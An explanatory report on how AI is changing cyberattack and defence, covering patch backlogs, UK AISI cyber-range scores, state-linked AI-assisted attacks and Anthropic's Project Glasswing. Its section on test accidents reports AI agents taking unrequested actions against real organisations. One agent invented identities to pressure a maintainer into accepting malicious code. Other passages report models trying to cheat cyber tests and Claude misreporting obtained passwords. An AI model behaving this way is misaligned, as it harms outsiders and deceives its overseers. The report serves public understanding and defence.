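# How governments and AI developers fund and organise defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks

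## How AI changes computer attack and defence

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems to steal from, spy on, disrupt or damage them. Defence is mostly maintenance. Organisations keep track of the software they run, install updates, limit who can access it and prepare to recover from failures. AI has disrupted this routine because frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can now read code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human help, and it restricted the model to selected partners. This ability is dual-use because the same search for flaws can help someone repair the code or break in.

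Governments and AI developers have since begun to fund defence, partly with cash. AI companies also provide usage credits, which are prepaid use of their models, and trusted access, which lets vetted defenders use models or abilities that the company withholds from the public. Some schemes rely on a clearinghouse, a central body that receives reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to those who can fix them. The general aim is resilience, which means being able to resist an attack, keep essential services running and recover. Much of the worry concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as water, power, hospitals, banks and communications. Many of these systems use operational technology, which is computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Much of this technology is old and hard to update.

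### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For example, a hospital scanner, a bank's website and a few thousand other products might all use the same free software library to read image files. If a programmer forgot to check the length of one field in that library ten years ago, an attacker could build an image that overwrites the computer's memory.

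Until recently, finding a software flaw usually took an expert reading the code or a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Such tools produce long lists of candidates, many of them false alarms, so the finder next has to prove that the flaw is real by building an input that triggers it. An attacker goes on to build an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or do damage. A flaw is a zero-day if no fix existed when someone found or first used it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in this field, cites an older measurement in which zero-day attacks ran for 312 days on average before disclosure.

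In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can repair it and withholds the details for a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw in that time. Lbath and colleagues quote an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year.

The report on the image library goes to an open-source maintainer. Maintainers look after freely shared code that others build on, often without pay. The maintainer works out whether the report is genuine and how serious it is, then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and checks that it breaks nothing else before releasing it. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability.

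A patch protects only those who install it. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes what installation involves. A hospital, for example, must first know that its scanner contains the vulnerable software library. It then judges the risk, obtains the patch, checks that it has not been tampered with, tests it, schedules the installation, installs it, restarts the machine if necessary and confirms that the change took effect. It may also have to wait for a scheduled outage, update other software first or train staff. Where people's safety depends on the equipment, the manufacturer may require extensive testing and certification, and a hospital that installs the patch without the manufacturer's approval may void its warranty. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the scanner's software, the scanner will get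 no more patches. Even for ordinary programs on office machines, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's computers.

Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. NIST notes that risk usually rises once a flaw is public. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

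### Which steps get faster

AI has so far helped most with the early steps. Lbath and colleagues collected evidence on real software rather than test puzzles, and found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, validate and patch flaws without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the discovery and validation too. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) says AI has reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and engineer exploits from months to hours. Prices have dropped too. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, describes an earlier system called CVE-GENIE that reproduced 51% of 841 publicly known flaws at $2.77 per flaw. Because those flaws were already public, the figure is much better evidence of the cost of turning an announced flaw into a working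 attack than of the cost of finding a new one.

Models also write patches, but whether this will clear the backlog of unfixed bugs is in dispute. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) grants that research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the bugs in some benchmarks. A patch counts as plausible if it stops the original demonstration of the bug from working and passes the existing tests, and somebody had already located and described the benchmark bugs. Sistany mainly argues that writing the patch was seldom the slow step. The expensive parts are working out what else the change might break, adapting it to every older version still in use, fitting it into a release and getting customers to upgrade. Sistany bases this argument on a list of tasks, and admits to knowing of no published cost breakdown that would settle it.

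The evidence is mixed on whether attackers now exploit flaws sooner. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report on break-ins, estimates that in 2025 attackers started using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages as 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. But Lbath and colleagues compared 2026 with a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws had more than doubled, while the time from report to fix, and from disclosure to attack, had not noticeably changed.

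These results are compatible. The Google series ends in 2025 and averages over flaws that attackers exploited, many of them zero-days, so it shows an acceleration that was well under way before the 2026 models. The other comparison sets 2026 against earlier years and shows no break in speed so far. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's restricted release, similarly found no sign that the doubling had overloaded vendors. It used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which logs the date it reports each flaw to a vendor and publishes once the vendor has shipped a fix. These records therefore omit unfixed flaws, and the study acknowledges that the shortage of repair capacity may lie among flaws nobody has disclosed yet.

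Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent software updates as AI exposes decades of neglected code, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

### A backlog, with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation starts with no backlog, then confirms 100 flaws and repairs 40 every week. After half a year, it would have (100 − 40) × 26 = 1,560 unrepaired flaws. If discovery doubled but repair stayed the same, it would have (200 − 40) × 26 = 4,160.

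| Confirmed per week | Repaired per week | Backlog after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 1,560 |
| 200 | 40 | 4,160 |
| 200 | 80 | 3,120 |
| 200 | 140 | 1,560 |

If an organisation finds 100 vulnerabilities a week and repairs 40, its backlog grows by 60 a week. Doubling discovery alone raises that growth to 160 a week, about 2.7 times the original rate. If repairs also double, the backlog still grows by 120 a week, twice the original rate. To keep growth at 60 a week, the organisation would need to make 140 repairs a week, three and a half times as many as it started with.

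*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this more fully, treating an enterprise as a web of connected systems with limited queues for repair. Unlike the sum above, it accounts for new code adding flaws and for overloaded staff sorting reports less well. Its results come from a model, not from observing real firms. Sistany reports some evidence from real organisations, using figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The workload had grown by 78%. Teams closed the items they got to in a median of nine days, about as quickly as before, but they got to a smaller share of the total. These figures predate the frontier models of 2026.

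None of this measures danger directly, because finding a flaw does not create it. The image library was just as vulnerable during the ten years before anyone looked. Finding a flaw increases the danger if attackers learn of it before users have installed the repair. This can happen if someone publishes the details early, if users don't install an available patch, or if a thief steals the list of unrepaired flaws. Sistany thinks such a list is more valuable to an attacker than the source code, because the searching, checking and rating are already done. The flaws left on the list may also be worse than average, because teams make the easier repairs first and the harder ones tend to involve flaws deep in a system's design.

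The rate of independent rediscovery is harder to judge. At 5.7% a year, other people would find about 89 of 1,560 flaws that an organisation kept private for a year. That estimate dates from when finding flaws required scarce experts. If attackers run similar models over the same code, the rate could be far higher, which would make it risky to leave a flaw unfixed on the assumption that nobody else knows of it.

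A flaw in code that no outsider can reach may go unrepaired for months without harming anyone. A June 2026 CISA directive to federal agencies therefore ranks flaws by whether the system faces the public internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. The worst combinations get a three-day deadline. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reported that at one agency CISA examined, only 1% of flaws needed such speed and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Most announcements in this field give a raw count of unrepaired flaws, which is a poor measure of risk until the flaws are sorted by urgency.

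### Who pays for security, and who suffers without it

Money explains much of the delay. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large class of firms that run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Such practices are common in Britain, where government figures cited in the paper show that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

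Firms have a financial reason to neglect security. A firm pays the whole cost of its security, but when thieves copy its customer records, much of the damage falls on the customers, and the firm is rarely liable for it. Economists call such a cost an externality. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. Buyers unintentionally add to the problem because they cannot see how many known flaws a product contains, so they have no reason to pay more for a safer one.

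For a long time the gamble also usually worked. Skilled attackers were few and their time was expensive, so they concentrated on rich targets. A small manufacturer with bad passwords was safe because it was not worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this by lowering the cost of each additional attack, and they think many firms will invest only after suffering heavy losses. In a well-known 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. This is because an attacker will probably find a vulnerability the defender missed when both have searched little, but a defender who searches enough can find nearly all of them. Murphy and Stone caution that defenders gain this advantage only if they do spend.

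The problem is clearest in shared code. Thousands of companies use the image library and would gain if it were safer, but each can leave the others to pay for the work. The maintainer has no customers to charge. More bug reports can make a maintainer's position worse if they arrive without help to deal with them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-report programmes to excess demand, including the one at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

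An AI company might pay to fix other people's software for several reasons. It might feel that it owes something to the people its product exposes to attack, because developers trained their models to write code because code sells, and skill at finding and exploiting flaws came with it. Its reputation would also suffer if someone traced a disaster to its model. Regulation is another reason. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) urged the US government to clarify developers' liability for cyber harms, and a company that already spends heavily on defence is better placed to argue against stricter rules. Finally, a maintainer who learns to work with donated credits may later become a paying customer, or bring one. A single grant can serve all these purposes, so the grant alone is not enough to tell which of them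 motivated the company.

### Attackers first, defenders later?

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a short expert study released by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in June 2026, predicts that attackers will gain an advantage in the near term. AI can readily reduce the steps and time needed for attackers' work, such as searching for flaws, building exploits and tricking people into giving up passwords. Defenders' work is harder to shorten because it includes watching systems, checking alarms, coordinating between teams and installing changes without breaking anything. Defenders must also protect everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

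The balance could later shift towards defenders, who can see inside their own systems while attackers mostly cannot. AI that continuously checks, patches and monitors those systems would give defenders an advantage that attackers would find hard to copy. The National Academies say this depends on sustained investment, better ways of measuring risk and capability, cooperation between government and industry, and incentives that reward security. They base the point about incentives on the early internet, when companies connected machines first and secured them only after years of serious incidents. They also say that limiting access to the strongest models may give defenders time, but that the limits are unlikely to last as the abilities spread. Paul England, one of the authors, was worried about the short term but "cautiously optimistic" about the longer term, according to the press release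 *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026).

The near-term half of this forecast is better supported, though it too rests more on reasoning about how the work is organised than on counts of attacks. The Academies also concede that there is no accepted measure of AI's cyber abilities. The later half is a possibility, but Withers gives a reason it might not happen. If the best results keep requiring a great deal of computing, defenders may be unable to afford it across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate the same computing power on a small part of them. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes by an AI tool that a defender such as a hospital cannot.

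The Academies made no formal recommendations, but many appear in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. It therefore recommends that American organisations harden their systems within months by using frontier models to find flaws, ranking them, patching the worst, and then keeping AI-based monitoring running. It also proposes that the government act as a clearinghouse, use its purchasing power to raise standards, and give up any zero-days found in its reviews of new models instead of saving them for espionage.

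CSIS and the Academies agree on incentives. Open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities will lag without outside help because they often lack money, urgency and expertise. Large technology firms, CSIS observes, have the means and the self-interest to protect themselves and their users in any case. CSIS wants Congress to appropriate funds for the organisations that lag and a coalition of private companies to contribute tools and staff, but it does not estimate the cost. It acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-based defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, which is hard to reconcile with a timetable of months. It also wants the companies in Anthropic's partner programme to help draft the security requirements for software that the government buys, which would let some large suppliers help write the rules for their own sales. Google.org, Google's philanthropic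 arm, funded the CSIS work.

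## The attacks and accidents that prompted action

Evidence about AI in computer attacks comes from tests, attacks by criminals and governments, and accidents in which AI agents under test targeted real outsiders. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools. The tests give the most precise results, but they use networks that nobody is defending.

### Tests on simulated networks

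Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and sets models to attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Many of AISI's other tests are single puzzles, such as breaking into one program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A range is harder because the model has to apply what it learns on one machine to the next and keep to a plan throughout.

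In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower is built around operational technology, but the April version had got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers.

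The newest scores, from July, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's blog listed no later scores in late October. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, like GLM-5.2 in the table below.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Attempts that finished (of 10) |
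|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The open-weight results matter because a company can close an attacker's account but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full run on the range uses 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. This many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with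 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A real network would be harder to attack than the range, which has no defenders or detection software. The model is also not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that there was a route to full control. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that a model such as Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it initial access and directs it to attack.

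Defenders would make a large difference in a 32-step attack. If they had a hypothetical 5% chance at each step of noticing the attacker and shutting them out, the attacker would have about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of completing all 32 steps. If the chance of discovery were 10% per step, that would fall to about 3%. But many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, so the undefended range may be fairly realistic for them. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

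The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so a member of the public would have had more trouble getting the same help. But the models were still improving when they reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to spend more might get further.

Newer models have gone beyond the July scores on other tests. Irregular, a security lab, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

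There is some dispute about whether the models of spring 2026 were a sudden jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional hearing that they were in line with a long trend. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His main evidence is a test of general programming skill. Researchers had forecast a score of 87% for early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

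AISI measured cyber skills directly and got a different result. It rates tasks by how long a human expert would take, and tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. AISI's measure is more relevant, but it includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so it can't show how far above the trend they are. Still, a doubling time of under five months was already alarming before either model appeared, so Meserole is right that nobody should have been caught off guard.

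### Attacks by criminals and governments

Attacks using AI have so far been less impressive than the tests. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress in November, highlights two cases from this year, both taken from industry reports. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second check at login.

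AI helped the unskilled February attacker try to get into a great many systems, some of which had almost no protection. The attacker didn't need a software flaw, new or old. Two-factor authentication would probably have prevented the break-ins, but a programme that pays only for finding and repairing flaws in code would not have helped the victims.

The June case is more sophisticated. Attackers built a laboratory to develop malicious software that security products would miss. In it, several AI agents searched security research for new techniques, tested them against different products and reported the results. This was preparation rather than a break-in, but it could eventually matter to well-defended organisations, which rely on such products.

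In November 2025 Anthropic reported the best-known case of AI doing most of an attack. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were carrying out legitimate tests. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

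Anthropic named none of the victims, and its account rests on its own records. A developer is well placed to see how people misuse its model, but it also has an interest in appearing vigilant. Still, the outline of the account is plausible given what AISI later measured. Other states seem to be doing similar things. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage from scouting targets to stealing data. He added that relatively unskilled criminals were making money from AI-written ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

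### The attacks on American water systems

Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, according to a CISA count reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). They went after programmable logic controllers, small computers that control industrial equipment, which the utilities had left reachable from the internet. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, and some places had to issue boil-water notices or run their equipment by hand, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. WWD's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* notes that utilities in Minnesota, which suffered a coordinated series of attacks, kept the water safe by switching to manual operation.

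Nobody has firmly established who was responsible, but *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported in August that suspicion had fallen on groups linked to Iran. The FBI, CISA and NSA had already issued an advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they widened on 22 July to cover controllers from more manufacturers.

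AI's role in these attacks is easy to overstate. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, ran under a headline saying that AI was "supercharging" hacks of everyday utilities. The official evidence linking AI to attacks on utilities is a second advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), published on 19 August. It describes attackers who used AI to write programs that exploit one family of Siemens controllers, and who disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The sectors they targeted most included water, energy, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

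The agencies judged that these attackers were probably scouting and preparing to cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, notes that the agencies mainly described reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction. So there is good evidence that attackers have used AI to prepare attacks on American water systems, but it does not establish that AI had anything to do with the boil-water notices in July.

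AI may well play a part in the next attacks. The agencies think it dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack on industrial equipment, which used to be a specialist's job. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports, based on a test, that Claude could help attackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. But the agencies' first recommendations are familiar ones, which are to find out which controllers you own, install the patches and take the controllers off the public internet. A small utility needs someone with the time to do this far more than it needs a frontier model.

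### Accidents during tests

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely shared AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on the breach in August. AISI also had an accident the same month, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes in detail.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It had turned off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took actions nobody had asked for against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the count is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

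That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It has since announced tighter network controls and live monitoring.

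AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI thinks they were simply trying to finish the task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The faults cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved similarly with correct instructions. It is unclear whether the main agent understood that its targets were real.

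Other tests suggest that more than one model has this tendency. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in another AISI study tried to get around the rules of cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

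These accidents cast doubt on whether choosing users carefully can make a dangerous model safe. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, and it had the filters off because of that trust. An open-source maintainer stopped the worst attempt while reading a proposed change, a kind of work that maintainers already lack time for.

### Whether attacks have increased

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that break-ins increased by about 4% in the year to June 2026, compared with 27% in the previous edition. This is a smaller increase than one might expect if AI has made attacks cheaper. CrowdStrike, a large American security company, sells software that watches for intruders and a service in which its staff hunt for them, and the report frequently recommends both. The figures come largely from its own customers, who are presumably better protected than organisations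 such as rural water utilities.

The fall from 27% to 4% does not show a slowdown, because the two growth rates measure different things. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) explains that earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person was actively working inside the victim's systems, while the 2026 edition also counts automated attacks. CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude, high-volume ones, and says that the risk has not fallen. That may be so, but if a rise and a plateau both mean that the danger is as great as ever, the count is not much use as a measure of danger.

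CrowdStrike's other prominent figure concerns flaws for which somebody had published a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack. Of the exploitation it saw of those flaws between January and June 2026, 88% came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. This doesn't mean that attackers used 88% of all published demonstrations within two days. If researchers published ten demonstrations, attackers ignored eight, and the other two led to 100 attacks, 88 of them in the first two days, the figure would still be 88%.

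Not all early use of a published exploit is hostile. After a researcher released an exploit for a Linux flaw called CopyFail on 29 April, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours involved testing with the public code. But a group linked to Belarus used the exploit against a Ukrainian government body just over 20 hours after the flaw became public.

The 4% figure is about how many intrusions there were and the 88% figure is about how soon attackers used a certain kind of flaw, so the two are compatible. Attackers can exploit a flaw sooner after it becomes known without carrying out more intrusions. Many intrusions also don't begin with a software flaw. CrowdStrike found that break-ins that probably started with a deceptive phone call doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

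Neither figure shows how much AI contributed. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) says that AI is now "embedded across modern adversary operations", but in the report it says that rapid exploitation began before frontier AI was widely used to find flaws. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten the interval further. It also reports that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its staff to check as people do. Many companies now use agents for ordinary work, so this figure is not a count of AI attacks, and CrowdStrike says the agents' activity makes malicious behaviour harder to pick out.

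The speed of exploitation is a serious problem for defenders, whatever its cause. Even CISA's three-day deadline for fixing the most urgent flaws may be too long. If the three days began when a demonstration came out, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw would have happened at least a day before the deadline.

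## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its later funds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. Project Glasswing, named after a butterfly with transparent wings, would instead give access to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

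The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. About 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security bodies. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many free programs.

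The credits pay only for running the model. After the preview, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens, enough for a great deal of searching. But a volunteer maintainer with no time to write patches needs paid help, and only the $4 million could fund that.

### What Mythos found

Anthropic held Mythos back because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, the model found zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary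 user full control of the machine.

Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a library for reading and writing video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it. Running the line reveals the flaw only if the input triggers it, and a model that reads the code can work out what that input would be. The maintainers had patched all these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

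By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

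The Mozilla figure is the most useful of these because it counts fixed flaws. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, and it withheld most details to avoid helping attackers. It also did not say who had rated the flaws' severity, which matters because a separate scan showed that the model's own ratings were often too high.

In that scan, Anthropic ran Mythos over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, then tried to reproduce each problem, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainer. By 22 May the reviewers had checked 1,752 of the candidates that Mythos rated high or critical. Of these, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%)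 as high or critical.

Mythos seldom reported nonexistent flaws, but it often overstated the severity of real ones. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws relies on the model's own ratings, the true number could be thousands lower. Anthropic, which keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, also counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable (Anthropic, 2026). The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

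Some of the confirmed flaws were dangerous. One, in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and so run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to customers. Outside evidence also suggests that discovery has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, found a spike in severe flaws reported by 21 large software organisations, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it.

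### From report to repair

Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's early totals to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
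| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months. The number without a patch still tripled, because the total reported rose by about 3,500 and the total patched by about 530.

These figures probably understate the repairs, because patches lag behind reports and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic conceded in May that the low number also reflected a real problem, and that Mythos was adding to the load on an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

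Companies working on their own code moved faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was publicly available and less capable than Mythos at this work. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they controlled the code they were repairing, while most open-source fixes need a volunteer and a round of private disclosure. If that is right, a stronger model would do little to reduce the open-source backlog unless somebody also paid for the labour.

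Anthropic also has its own queue. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but many are real flaws that Anthropic says it has not reported because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an outside check.

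Outsiders can verify little of this until Anthropic releases the details. For now, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. This makes it hard to invent or embellish a discovery afterwards, but it does not establish that the flaw mattered.

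The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained that two months after the launch Anthropic had revealed details of only 27 of 1,611 entries. Disclosure has since sped up somewhat. By November, its findings had received 230 records in CVE, the standard public catalogue of flaws, and the dashboard listed more than 90 of them as published.

The security company VulnCheck examined the entries and found several flaws that had apparently been patched before Anthropic reported them. Some maintainers may have found the flaws themselves. In a similar case, another security company, AISLE, found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to doubt the old estimate that other people rediscover only 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year.

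Anthropic also found that many of its reported findings repeated others it had already sent, so it lowered the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). It now counts a flaw as patched only if the patch followed its report.

### Who gets the model

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from sectors the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

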